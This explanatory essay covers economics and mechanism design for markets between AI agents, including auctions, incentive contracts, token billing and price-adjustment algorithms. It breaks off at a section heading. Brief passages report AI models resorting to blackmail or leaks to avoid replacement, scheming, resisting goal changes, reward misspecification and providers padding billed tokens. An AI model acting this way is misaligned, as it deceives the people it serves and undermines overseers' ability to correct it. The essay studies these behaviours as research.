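# Programmed objectives and markets between AI agents

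## Incentives, objectives and markets: the basic ideas

In markets between AI agents, software systems buy, sell, bid and bargain for people or firms. The study of these markets draws on economics, which explains how people respond to pay, profit and penalties, and on computer science, which builds programs that pursue an assigned goal. An agent here is a software system that chooses actions, such as bids, offers or purchases. The deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent to work and that the agent is supposed to act for.

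Suppose a firm rents 1,000 hours of computing time a week at $2 an hour and wants to pay less. It can ask an employee to find a lower price and promise her a tenth of whatever she saves. If she spends an afternoon comparing suppliers and gets the price down to $1.50, the firm saves $500 and she earns $50. The bonus is an incentive, which is a reward or penalty that makes an action worth taking for someone who already has interests of their own. Whether it works depends on those interests, so an employee who would rather have the afternoon than the $50 will not search.

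Economists call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when their interests or information differ from yours. (Here "agent" means anyone who acts for another, not just software.) The firm could instead tell a software agent to minimise the cost of the same 1,000 hours. That instruction is a programmed objective, meaning a goal given to an agent through code, a reward function in training, or written instructions. The software has no interest in free time, so it needs no bonus. The firm still has to get its goal into the software, and these three methods differ considerably in how reliable the result is.

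### How an objective gets into an agent

A programmer can write the objective as code. For computing time, that might be a rule that collects quotes every hour and takes the lowest one from an approved list. Anyone who reads the program can work out what it will do, and when things go wrong the fault lies in the rule. The economist Hal Varian describes such a fault in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*. A selling agent accepts any offer above the lowest price its owner would take. A buyer starts at zero and raises the offer in small steps until the agent accepts, so the owner gets a poor deal, only slightly more than that minimum, even though the code ran as written.

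Alternatively, the programmer can write only a scoring rule and leave the behaviour to training. In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries out actions, a reward function assigns each result a number, and training adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. An agent meant to buy computing cheaply might lose one point for each dollar spent and 100 points for each late job. A person can read this formula but not the behaviour it produces, which is stored in the network's many numerical settings. If the formula leaves out lost files, training does nothing to steer the agent away from suppliers that lose them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a handbook chapter for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare a reward function to a contract that cannot cover every contingency, and write that although AI agents are optimisers, we cannot be sure what they are optimising.

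The newest method is to give a trained language model a written instruction, such as "keep our computing bill as low as you can without delaying Friday's reports". This takes a minute and no programming. A good model will also infer much that the instruction omits, for instance that a low price does not make up for losing the data. But this is the least certain of the three methods, because the agent's behaviour also depends on much that the deployer did not choose. The developer has trained the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then tuned it further, and may have added filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that users generally do not see). There is also no formula to check the behaviour against, so the deployer can only watch what the agent does in the cases that come up.

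Evidence on how well instructions shape models' behaviour is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) in which language models chose much as a textbook expected-utility maximiser would, and work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) that disputes whether the models have stable, steerable preferences. They also cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes. The model then suggested that a user with marital troubles try hiring an assassin, which was not part of the objective and which the original model did not do. These findings concern models from 2025 or earlier, and Hadfield and Koh warn that they may not hold for later ones, so a deployer has to test the specific model it uses.

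One agent can have all three kinds of objective at once. For example, its developer may train the model with rewards, its deployer may instruct it in English, and a hard-coded cap may limit its spending.

### What a market does

Even an agent with a clear instruction to save money needs to know what things cost, and a market helps it find out. Suppose one firm has a job worth $5 that needs an hour of machine time, and a second firm has an hour that it would otherwise use for a job worth $1.50. If the first firm buys the hour for $3, the seller gains $1.50 and the buyer gains $2. Welfare, the total value that an allocation gives to all participants before payments between them, rises from $1.50 to $5. The $3 payment doesn't affect welfare because one firm receives what the other pays.

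Neither firm had to know anything about the other's job. Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988) bases its case for markets inside computer systems on this property of prices. The price of an input reflects demand from the rest of the system, so a producer can follow the simple local rule of producing as long as its output sells for more than its inputs cost. When a data centre fails, the price of an hour of computing rises, and an agent whose work can wait will put it off, even though no one has told it about the failure. In *Incentive Engineering* (1988), Drexler and Miller expected the price of processor time to vary between processors and from moment to moment, because objects in the system could often trade it off against storage, communication or quality of service.

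Miller and Drexler also quote the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought the word "incentives" somewhat misleading when applied to prices. He believed prices matter less for making people work hard than for showing them what is worth doing. As Miller and Drexler put it, "the goal is not to make software sweat", but the second function of prices applies fully to software.

Prices reflect what people want only under certain conditions. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent will sometimes buy things its owner did not really want. In a large market, prices still reflect what people want if these mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If many agents share a bias, such as favouring one marketplace, or if a third party manipulates their choices, prices may reflect that bias or manipulation.

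Participants can also misreport on purpose. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, a paper on allocating computing resources, considers schedulers that divide machine time according to a weight for each task. Users who set their own weights have a strong incentive to ask for the highest one every time. Once everyone does this, the weights no longer show which tasks are urgent.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from the result the designer wants and works back to rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns participants' messages or bids into an allocation and payments. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, write a participant's utility as *u = v + p*, where *v* is the value of the outcome to that participant and *p* is the payment they receive from the mechanism (negative if they pay).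 A mechanism is truthful if each participant gets the highest *u* available by reporting their real value, whatever the others report.

### A second-price auction with three bidders

The standard example is the second-price (Vickrey) auction. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a supplier sells one machine for one night. The night is worth $90 to firm A, $70 to firm B and $40 to firm C, and each firm's agent knows only its own firm's value. If all three agents bid their real values, A wins and pays $70, gaining $20. The table shows what happens when only one agent misstates its value.

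| Departure | Winner and price | Gain to the firm that departed |
|---|---|---|
| None | A pays $70 | (A gains $20, B and C gain $0) |
| A bids $150 | A pays $70 | $20, as before |
| A bids $60 | B pays $60 | $0 instead of $20 |
| B bids $95 | B pays $90 | a loss of $20 instead of $0 |
| B bids $50 | A pays $50 | $0, as before |
| C bids $75 | A pays $75 | $0, as before |

In a second-price auction, no bidder can gain by bidding anything other than its value. Let *v* be a bidder's value and *m* the highest rival bid. The bidder's own bid determines whether it wins, but if it wins, it pays *m*. Winning is worth *v − m*, so the bidder does best to win when *v* is above *m* and lose when *v* is below *m*. Bidding exactly *v* ensures this even if the bidder doesn't know *m*.

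In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, by contrast, a truthful bid of $90 would leave A with no gain, so A has to bid lower and guess how much lower. If A expects B to bid around $50 and offers $55, but B offers $60, the machine goes to B. Welfare is then $70 instead of $90, only because A guessed wrong.

Varian acknowledges several limits of the second-price rule. It does not maximise the seller's revenue. If bidders value the machine at $90, $10 and $5, it sells for $10. The usual remedy is a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller will not sell. New Zealand's government set no reserve price when it sold radio spectrum this way, with what Varian calls unfortunate results. The rule also discourages false bids only from bidders acting alone. In the table, B gains nothing by bidding $50, but that bid saves A $20, so A might well pay B to make it.

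Bids also have to be binding. Australia auctioned licences for satellite television in 1993, and a company called Ucom won one with a bid of A$212 million. It defaulted on that bid and then on the next-highest, which was also its own. After several more defaults, it took the licence for A$117 million.

Varian thought that mechanism design might suit software better than people, since the theory assumes an ability to calculate that people lack and programs may have. But a buying agent must hold its owner's maximum price to bid at all, and a seller who learned that A would pay up to $90 could demand $89.99. A truthful auction removes this danger within the auction itself, because A loses nothing by disclosing the figure there. It offers less protection in later sales, since, as Varian notes, records of past behaviour can be used to estimate what a buyer will pay. A supplier that saw A's bid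 on Monday could use it to set its reserve price on Tuesday.

### From task announcements to trading agents

Economists had worked out most of this theory before computer scientists took it up. Novikov's survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) dates Leonid Hurwicz's founding papers to 1960–1973, and the auctions and payment rules of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves to 1961–1973. The revelation principle followed between 1973 and 1979. In its simplest form, it states that if a mechanism gives every participant a best strategy regardless of what the others do, the same outcome can be achieved by a mechanism in which each participant's best strategy is to report truthfully. The proof is to build into the rules the strategy each participant would have followed given its value, so that the participant need only report that value.

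In computing, *A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) described an auction in which the price of computer time moved with demand and more important projects could get better access. Bidding between machines came later. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described computers distributing work among themselves by a procedure like tendering. A machine with a task broadcasts a description of the task, the requirements, the bid format and the deadline. Machines able to do the work send bids, and the announcing machine awards the contract. In Smith's example, a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic, a bid listed the bidder's position and sensors but no price. The machines were all working on one problem, so none of them stood to gain by exaggerating.

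Miller and Drexler's 1988 papers added money and owners, an approach they called "agoric", after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. Storage space and processor time have owners who charge for their use, programs pass these charges on to the programs they serve, and the final user pays for everything. Programs can also add royalties and earn a profit for their authors. Wellman's 1993 paper *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* gave the name "market-oriented programming" to solving allocation problems by computing the equilibrium of an artificial economy.

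In work first presented in 1999, Nisan and Ronen observed that computers on the internet belong to different people and will probably do whatever benefits their owners. An algorithm therefore cannot safely rely on every machine to follow instructions, and the designer has to add payments. They applied the idea to sending a message through a network in which each link has its own owner and its own private cost. If a direct link costs its owner 3 and the cheapest alternative route costs 5, the mechanism uses the direct link and pays its owner 5. As in the second-price auction, the owner cannot raise that payment by overstating the cost, and would lose the business by claiming more than 5. Nisan and Ronen also identified a difficulty specific to computing: finding the best allocation takes impractically long for some problems, and using a good approximation instead usually removes the incentive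 to report truthfully.

By 2015 the two fields had drawn so close that Parkes and Wellman's *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* described the aim of AI research as a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*, Parkes wondered how norms would change once people's software agents could talk to each other whenever someone wanted to buy something. Language models made the question practical because they can take a goal in ordinary words. Hadfield and Koh quote an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, who in 2023 imagined an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. By 2025 language-model agents were trading with real money, though on a far smaller scale.

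### One owner or many

Smith's sensors belonged to a single system, while the links in Nisan and Ronen's network belonged to rivals. This difference in ownership matters more to the design of a market between agents than any difference in the software.

When all the agents belong to one owner, that owner sets every objective and keeps all the money. Payments between the agents then only circulate, as Miller and Drexler observe. They use some computation and may produce prices that help coordinate the work. An agent that overstates its need for machine time is badly programmed, and the owner can rewrite it. Agents can still come into conflict if the owner tells each one to maximise its own income, but the owner can change that instruction.

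When agents belong to owners with opposed interests, neither owner can rewrite the other's program. In the sale of the machine hour above, any price between $1.50 and $5 leaves both firms better off, and each dollar added to the price moves a dollar from the buyer to the seller. An agent that hides what the hour is really worth to its deployer may be doing what the deployer asked, so getting honest reports requires rules that make honesty the better choice. This is true even when the agents run on the same software, since two firms bidding against each other for one machine may rent the same language model from the same developer and each instruct it to win the machine cheaply.

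## What a programmed objective replaces and what it leaves unsolved

A firm can rewrite its software agent's objective but not an employee's tastes. The standard economic model of what those tastes cost an employer shows which part of the cost software can remove.

### The cost of motivating a worker

Suppose a worker's output equals effort *e* plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². Each unit of output is worth 1 to the employer, who sees the output but not the effort, and so cannot tell low effort from bad luck. Effort is as unpleasant to the worker as losing *e*²/2 in pay, so each extra unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last. The worker also dislikes uncertain pay, and values a wage at its average minus *r*/2 times its variance, where *r* measures the dislike of risk.

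The employer pays a fixed sum plus a share *b* of output. One more unit of effort earns the worker *b* and costs *e*, so the worker chooses *e = b*. The surplus, meaning output minus the costs of effort and risk, is then

*b − b²/2 − rσ²b²/2*.

This is largest when *b* = 1/(1 + *rσ*²). *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) gives the same formula as the standard result, with an extra term for the cost of effort that equals 1 here. The fixed sum only divides the surplus between the two sides. The table shows the case *rσ*² = 1.

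| Arrangement | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker keeps half of output | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Worker keeps all output | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Employer can command effort | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best bonus share is 0.5, which produces a surplus of 0.25, half of what the employer could get by commanding effort directly. Half of the loss comes from the worker doing too little, and the other half from the worker bearing risk.

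Suppose a software agent replaces the worker. The firm pays the computing bill, *e*²/2, and the agent's objective is expected output minus that bill. The agent chooses *e* = 1, because further effort would add more to the bill than to expected output, and the surplus is 0.5. Output is still noisy, but the risk no longer falls on anyone who is averse to it.

Either of the software's two advantages would have been enough to avoid the loss. A person who dislikes work but not risk could pay the employer 0.5 up front, keep all the output and choose *e* = 1. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes this as selling the project to the agent, and notes that the agent must have the money. A person who dislikes risk but not work would put in full effort for a fixed wage. The loss appears only when the employer cannot see effort and the worker dislikes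 both work and risk.

Recovering the whole 0.25 takes several assumptions:

- Measured output includes everything the firm cares about, and the objective counts computing at its true cost.
- The agent really pursues this objective, and no outsider can change it.
- The agent knows enough about the task to find the best level of effort.
- The firm itself does not mind risk.
- Whoever decides how much computing to use also pays for it.

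Hadfield and Koh write that most people dislike work, whereas designers can "ostensibly" give AI agents reward functions that prevent shirking, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. Because the difficulty of managing people helps limit the size of firms, they expect large consequences for industry if this is right.

Suppose a team of two workers, with the effort costs above and no dislike of risk, splits its output equally. Each worker receives half of what their own effort adds, so each chooses *e* = 0.5, and together they produce a surplus (total output minus total cost) of 0.75 instead of 1. If the firm programs two agents to maximise that surplus, both choose *e* = 1, and the firm doesn't need to find out what each agent contributed.

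The word "ostensibly" matters because Hadfield and Koh caution that nobody can be sure what a trained agent optimises. They add that such agents may be harder to control than people and may find ways to cheat that people cannot detect. A firm with that worry still has to monitor the agent, but to check what it is trying to do rather than whether it is trying hard.

### Why objectives have gaps

The first assumption in the list, that measured output includes everything the firm cares about, is hard to meet for the same reason contracts are hard to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall well short of this. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if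 a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the causes of these gaps with causes of faulty reward functions. Neither the parties to a contract nor a designer can foresee everything, and both drafting and engineering take time and money. A contract cannot usefully depend on facts that a court cannot verify, just as a reward function cannot depend on things that nobody yet knows how to make a system learn. The parties may also leave a matter open because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, much as a designer may plan to revise a reward after a trial. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

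An example from earlier work on AI safety illustrates the difference between people and software. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and it trains in a room with no obstacles. Later someone puts a vase in its path. The robot gains nothing by going around the vase, so it knocks the vase over. A person whose contract pays only per box would walk around it. Her contract has the same gap, but she fills it with implied terms. She expects that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke the vase, and she would probably feel ashamed.

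She can also tell when the implied terms change. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody will care about the vase. But if the patients believe that breaking the vase will anger the gods and slow their recovery, keeping it intact matters a great deal. A fixed penalty for disturbing the surroundings would therefore be a poor substitute for her judgement.

An agent that fills gaps as she does has to predict what people would condemn and give that prediction weight when it acts. Language models are much better equipped to make this prediction than the box-carrying robot because they are trained on human writing. But a model can predict that people would object to breaking a vase and still break it if its training rewarded only carrying boxes. In late 2025, Hadfield and Koh still treated it as an open question how to build agents that use shared norms to fill gaps.

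In the meantime, contract theory suggests limiting rewards for what is easy to measure when other important goals are hard to measure. Test scores are easier to measure than creative thinking, so a teacher whose pay depends on scores will spend more time on test preparation. Economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that a flat salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car, whose designer can easily reward speed but can't reliably reward consideration for other drivers. A strong reward for speed would outweigh the reward for consideration, so the designer may do better to reward speed less.

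When an AI agent's reward differs from what its designer wants, the two are in effect playing a game, because each does best by its own measure at some expense to the other. This can happen even though the designer sets the agent's goal and so, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write, the agent "would seem" not to need incentives. With ordinary software, the designer can end the game by editing the reward, whereas an employer who wants to change a contract halfway through must buy the worker's consent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that designers might one day have to "buy out" very capable systems that resist changes to their goals.

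### The case for treating agents like employees

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that systems of agents already have both features of the principal-agent problem in economics, private information and conflicting goals. It considers a supervisor agent that divides a job among several sub-agents and combines their answers.

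Sub-agents have private information because each reads material that the supervisor does not, and the supervisor can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its numerical parameters, and the model's account of its reasoning may differ from how it reached the answer. The supervisor could check more, but it has no reason to delegate a job that takes longer to check than to do.

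Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a gold mine. A miner who works hard finds $2,000 of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 otherwise, while shirking reverses the odds. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, so the owner pays nothing and expects a profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. But the bonus is necessary only because digging is unpleasant. A software miner with the objective of finding gold would dig without it, even if the owner never saw it dig. Rauba and colleagues accept this point in general terms: private information alone "is not problematic" when incentives are fully aligned.

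Their argument therefore depends on the conflicting goals. They cite studies of scheming as evidence, defining scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance an objective other than the principal's. In experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025), models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The experiments simulated situations built around a conflict. They show that an agent can act on a goal its deployer did not intend, but they don't measure how often this happens in routine work such as sorting invoices.

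Rauba and colleagues propose borrowing remedies from economics, including bonuses, reputation systems, tournaments and audits. A bonus can only influence an agent that values it, and they acknowledge that the idea of a contract with a language model is still ill-defined. Audits don't depend on what the agent values, because they can catch a wrong answer whatever caused it.

Ray goes further and makes software agents risk-averse from the start. In his model, a designer picks the number of agents, *n*, and pays each one a share *b* of a single measure of the team's output, which gets noisier as the team grows. If the variance of the noise is σ²*n*², output sells for 1 and effort *e* costs *e*²/2, the best share for a team of a given size is 1/(1 + *rσ*²*n*²), where *r* is the agents' risk aversion, so larger teams get weaker incentives.

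When the designer can choose the team size as well, the best team has 1/√(*rσ*²) agents, and the best share is always 0.5. With *rσ*² = 0.01, the designer uses ten agents. If the variance quadruples, the designer cuts the team to five and keeps everyone's share the same. Ray proves that the share stays constant whenever the variance grows as a power of team size with an exponent greater than one. Under his other noise patterns, the share changes less than it would in a team of fixed size. The results are similar when a paid supervisor agent does the measuring.

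These results require *r* to be above zero, and the best team size grows without limit as *r* approaches zero. Ray expects machines to be risk-averse because a run of low payoffs could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down. This makes sense for an agent that has to fund itself from its earnings, but a firm that runs its own agents can top up their budgets. Something outside the model, such as the cost of coordination, then has to limit the team's size. Ray's results are theoretical, with numerical illustrations, and he leaves tests on real systems to future work.

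Unobserved behaviour can do harm even when nobody has a motive to cause it. Suppose a sub-agent reads forty contracts and summarises the three that look important, but leaves out another that has a costly penalty clause. The sub-agent gained nothing by the omission, and no bonus would have prevented the mistake, but a second reader or a random check might have. The table sorts the results so far by what they require.

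| Result or problem | Does it need an agent with interests of its own? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus share of 0.5 and the lost 0.25 | Yes, a dislike of both work and risk | A programmed objective |
| Bonus for the gold miner | Yes, a dislike of work | A programmed objective |
| Ray's constant share and finite team | Yes, a dislike of risk | Refilling the agents' budgets |
| Scheming | Yes, a goal that conflicts with the deployer's | Audits, and bonuses if the agent values them |
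| Broken vase | No, only a gap in the objective | Better objectives, knowledge of norms |
| Neglect of whatever is hard to measure | No, only an uneven objective | Weaker rewards for what is easy to measure |
| Omitted penalty clause | No, only unobserved behaviour | Logs, second readers, random checks |

### Paying for computation by the token

The last assumption in the list, that whoever chooses the amount of computing pays for it, also fails for many deployers. They rent a language model from a provider and pay by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The provider, a profit-seeking firm, controls how the model generates text and how the tokens are counted.

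Customers cannot see much of the output they pay for. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers typically show only a summary of it. OpenAI bills these hidden reasoning tokens as output, according to company documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). In the comparison in *CoIn* (2025), reasoning tokens often outnumbered answer tokens by ten to one or more.

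A provider could also miscount the tokens in text that the customer does see. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can break into tokens in several ways. If a model produces "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens instead of two. One safeguard is to make the provider disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, so that odd splits stand out.

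This makes cheating harder without ruling it out. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case, but a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some tokens, checks whether the result still looks plausible, and reports the true count if it does not. On 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, with a small Llama model, the program overcharged users by up to 11.2% when the model's settings allowed nearly all tokens. With stricter settings, the figure fell to 1.8% and then 0.28%. All three figures come from runs where a separate setting made the output unusually varied. The researchers ran the program themselves, so their results show how much a provider could overcharge, not what real providers do.

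The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. If two splits of the same text had different prices, the provider would report the more expensive one, so the price has to depend only on the text to keep reporting honest. And because a single character can itself be a token, the price of a word has to equal the sum of the prices of its characters. "Damascus" is then billed as eight characters however the provider splits it. Providers' costs still depend on tokens, though, so their profit margin varies from one text to another. Charging by the character also doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because the customer can't see the text to check the count.

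A provider can also raise the bill, even if it meters usage accurately, by having the model do more work than the answer is worth. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers that charge 25% above cost and a customer who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The first provider can answer briefly, with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or at length, with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1.

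| First provider's mode | Price | Customer's gain | Provider's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Long | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The second provider is less efficient and can offer the customer a gain of at most $0.38. The first can therefore choose the long mode, quadruple its profit and keep the customer, even though this reduces total value by $0.35. It does too much work, which is the reverse of shirking. Similarly, in the effort model, an agent that works at *e* = 1.5 instead of 1 produces more output, but the surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

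In experiments with Llama and Qwen models and reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found this kind of market to be up to 19% inefficient. They measured this with the price of anarchy, which compares the best achievable welfare with welfare in the worst equilibrium (an equilibrium is a situation in which no provider gains by changing only its own choice). They propose a reverse second-price auction, in which providers bid a price and an expected quality and the best offer wins. In the example, the first provider would win with its brief mode and the total would return to $1.15. However, the auction guarantees the customer only the value of the second-best offer, which here is $0.50 if the rival bids at cost. The customer gets $0.55 now, so the provider could gain more than the entire increase in the total.

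Other researchers have tried to detect padding. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could add irrelevant text to the hidden reasoning, which an accurate token count would not reveal. In *CoIn*'s scheme, the provider stores coded fingerprints of the hidden tokens, the customer checks a sample of them, and a separate test judges whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) would instead give a trusted third party access to the generation process to run a statistical test for misreporting as outputs accumulate.

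Both schemes need the provider's cooperation. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) offers a test that does not. It tested five ways for a provider to lengthen answers, all of which raised the bill substantially and left the answers about as useful as before. Once a provider had lengthened its answers, a second attempt to lengthen them added much less. A customer can therefore try to lengthen the answers itself and treat a small increase as a warning sign that the provider has already done so.

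### Contracts between learning agents

When agents belong to different owners, nobody can set all their objectives, so some researchers have returned to contracts, this time between programs. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) object that the usual way to make learning agents cooperate, adjusting their reward functions, assumes control over how each one trains. They instead have a principal, also a program, announce at each step what it will pay for each visible outcome. The agent then chooses an action that the principal cannot see. Payments, which are never negative, are added to the agent's reward and subtracted from the principal's.

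In the single-choice version of one of their examples, action A costs the agent 0.8 and leads to a good outcome 90% of the time, while action B is free and leads to one 10% of the time. The good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. Without a contract, the agent picks B and the principal expects about 0.16. If the principal offers 1 for the good outcome, the agent expects 0.1 from either action and, by the usual convention, picks the one the principal prefers. The principal's expected gain rises to 0.5. The agent keeps the 0.1 because the principal cannot fine it for bad outcomes.

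For longer tasks, Ivanov and colleagues have the agent find its best response to the current contracts, then have the principal improve the contracts given that response, and repeat. When both know the rules of a task with *T* steps, this process reaches an equilibrium in at most *T* + 1 rounds. When they don't, neural networks learn approximate answers by trial and error.

The experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth five times as much to it as one of the other colour, so both do better overall if each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal had to bring this about while paying the agents as little as possible. A simpler, handwritten payment rule achieved significantly lower welfare with the same total subsidy.

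The hand-written rule was inspired by a method from Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) that needs no outside principal. One agent proposes a contract that redistributes rewards among the players, and the others accept or veto it. Hadfield and Koh report that the learning agents studied by Haupt and colleagues (2022) cooperated better once they could write formal contracts with each other.

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, studies a principal that doesn't know at first what the agent wants, as when an insurer offers discounts to an unfamiliar client. The principal first finds out which payments change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. Helou proves that the average welfare lost per round, compared with the best possible policy, shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The proof assumes that the agent explores and responds reasonably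 well to rewards. According to earlier research that Helou surveys, a principal that can assume nothing about the agent's responses keeps losing at a steady rate.

In all these experiments and proofs, payments work because they count towards the number that the agent maximises. Hadfield and Koh note that today's agents usually train on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, and ask what sort of money or record-keeping would let them trade favours as people do. An agent that maximises only the number of customers served has no reason to give up an hour of machine time for $3 unless its deployer has made that payment part of its objective.

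## Markets among machines with one owner

A firm that owns all its agents can write payments into every agent's objective, or it can simply tell each agent what to do. The usual reason to run a market instead is that no single machine has all the information needed for a good plan. One machine has a long queue, another has jobs that can wait until morning, and both facts may change within a minute. A central planner would have to collect these facts, keep them current and search for the best schedule. With only 20 jobs and 10 machines, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign the jobs, too many to compare one by one. In a market, each agent solves its own small problem and reports how much it would buy at the current price.

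Prices used in this way are an algorithm, and the agents' self-interest is part of its design. Economic theory often assumes that buyers and sellers behave competitively, meaning that they ignore their own effect on prices. Among people, this is realistic only when the market has many small participants. Wellman points out that a programmer can write even a few large agents to behave competitively.

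### How prices adjust

The 19th-century French economist Léon Walras sketched a procedure for finding prices that economists call *tâtonnement*, or "groping". As a program, it has four steps:

1. An auctioneer program announces a price for each resource.
2. Each agent works out how much it would buy at those prices and reports the amounts.
3. The auctioneer raises the price of any resource for which demand exceeds supply, and lowers the price of any resource that would be left over.
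4. The auctioneer announces the new prices, and the process repeats until demand matches supply.

In the simplest version of the third step, the new price is the old price plus *α* × (demand − supply), where *α* sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose a firm has 100 machine hours to share out each night. At a price of *p* credits an hour, its reporting agent asks for 90 − 10*p* hours and its testing agent asks for 70 − 10*p*. The table shows what happens with *α* = 0.02 and a starting price of 1.

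| Round | Price | Reporting agent | Testing agent | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 72 | 52 | 124 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 67.2 | 47.2 | 114.4 |
| 4 | 2.57 | 64.3 | 44.3 | 108.6 |
| Eventually | 3.00 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

At 3 credits, one hour more or less is worth the same to both agents, so moving an hour from one to the other would add no value.

A larger adjustment can prevent the price from settling. With *α* = 0.1, the first excess of 40 hours pushes the price from 1 to 5. The agents then ask for only 60 hours. The shortfall of 40 pushes the price back to 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

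With several resources, even small price adjustments can fail to converge. Wellman gives a condition that guarantees convergence. Economists call it gross substitutability, and it holds when a rise in the price of one resource does not reduce demand for the others. Two similar processors meet this condition, because an agent priced out of one will turn to the other. Processor time and memory may not, because a job that gives up its processor time no longer needs the memory. For resources that agents use in fixed proportions, no known method finds equilibrium prices quickly in every case.

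Sometimes no price makes demand equal supply. Suppose two jobs are each worth 300 credits, and each needs 60 of the 100 hours and can't use fewer. Below 5 credits an hour, both jobs are worth running, so demand is 120 hours. Above 5 credits, neither is, so demand is zero. A central scheduler would run one of the jobs.

### Spawn and Walras

In 1992, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues described Spawn, a market that sold idle processor time on a network of workstations. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time under the second-price rule. Programs received funding, which they could spend on running tasks or pass on to subtasks. A user could give a program priority by funding it more. The test programs were simulations that split into many independent pieces, which suited a market well because each piece could run on whichever machine was cheapest.

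Wellman's system, named Walras after the economist, was more general. A programmer listed the goods and the agents, and the system computed the equilibrium. Each good had its own auction. An agent bid by submitting a demand curve, which gave the amount it would buy at every possible price of that good if all other prices stayed the same. The auction then found the price that balanced supply and demand, and agents revised any bids for other goods that the new price had made outdated. Wellman had the agents bid in random order because, when they all bid at once, they overreacted to the same imbalance and prices oscillated.

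He tested Walras on a shipping problem with four locations and two shippers, who were sending 10 units of cargo each in opposite directions. Both could use one link on which the cost per unit rose with traffic. The shippers first split the cost of each link in proportion to their use of it. Each sent 2.86 units over the shared link, for a total cost of 1,143. In the cheapest plan, each would send about 2.14 units over it, for a total cost of 1,136. The shippers overused the link because each paid only the average cost per unit and ignored how much its own cargo raised the other's bill.

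Wellman then added a "carrier" agent for each link and programmed it to maximise profit at the going prices. A carrier sells capacity up to the point where the price equals the cost of moving one more unit, so the shippers now faced the full cost of extra traffic. The shippers also received equal shares of the carriers' profits. The total cost fell to 1,136.

The saving is only 0.6%, but the example shows that an owner can change what a market achieves by adding agents or changing their instructions. In a third version, middlemen agents combined links into routes, so each shipper had to consider only two goods. That market behaved almost exactly like a message-routing algorithm from 1977 that involved no money.

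### Charging an agent for the delay it causes

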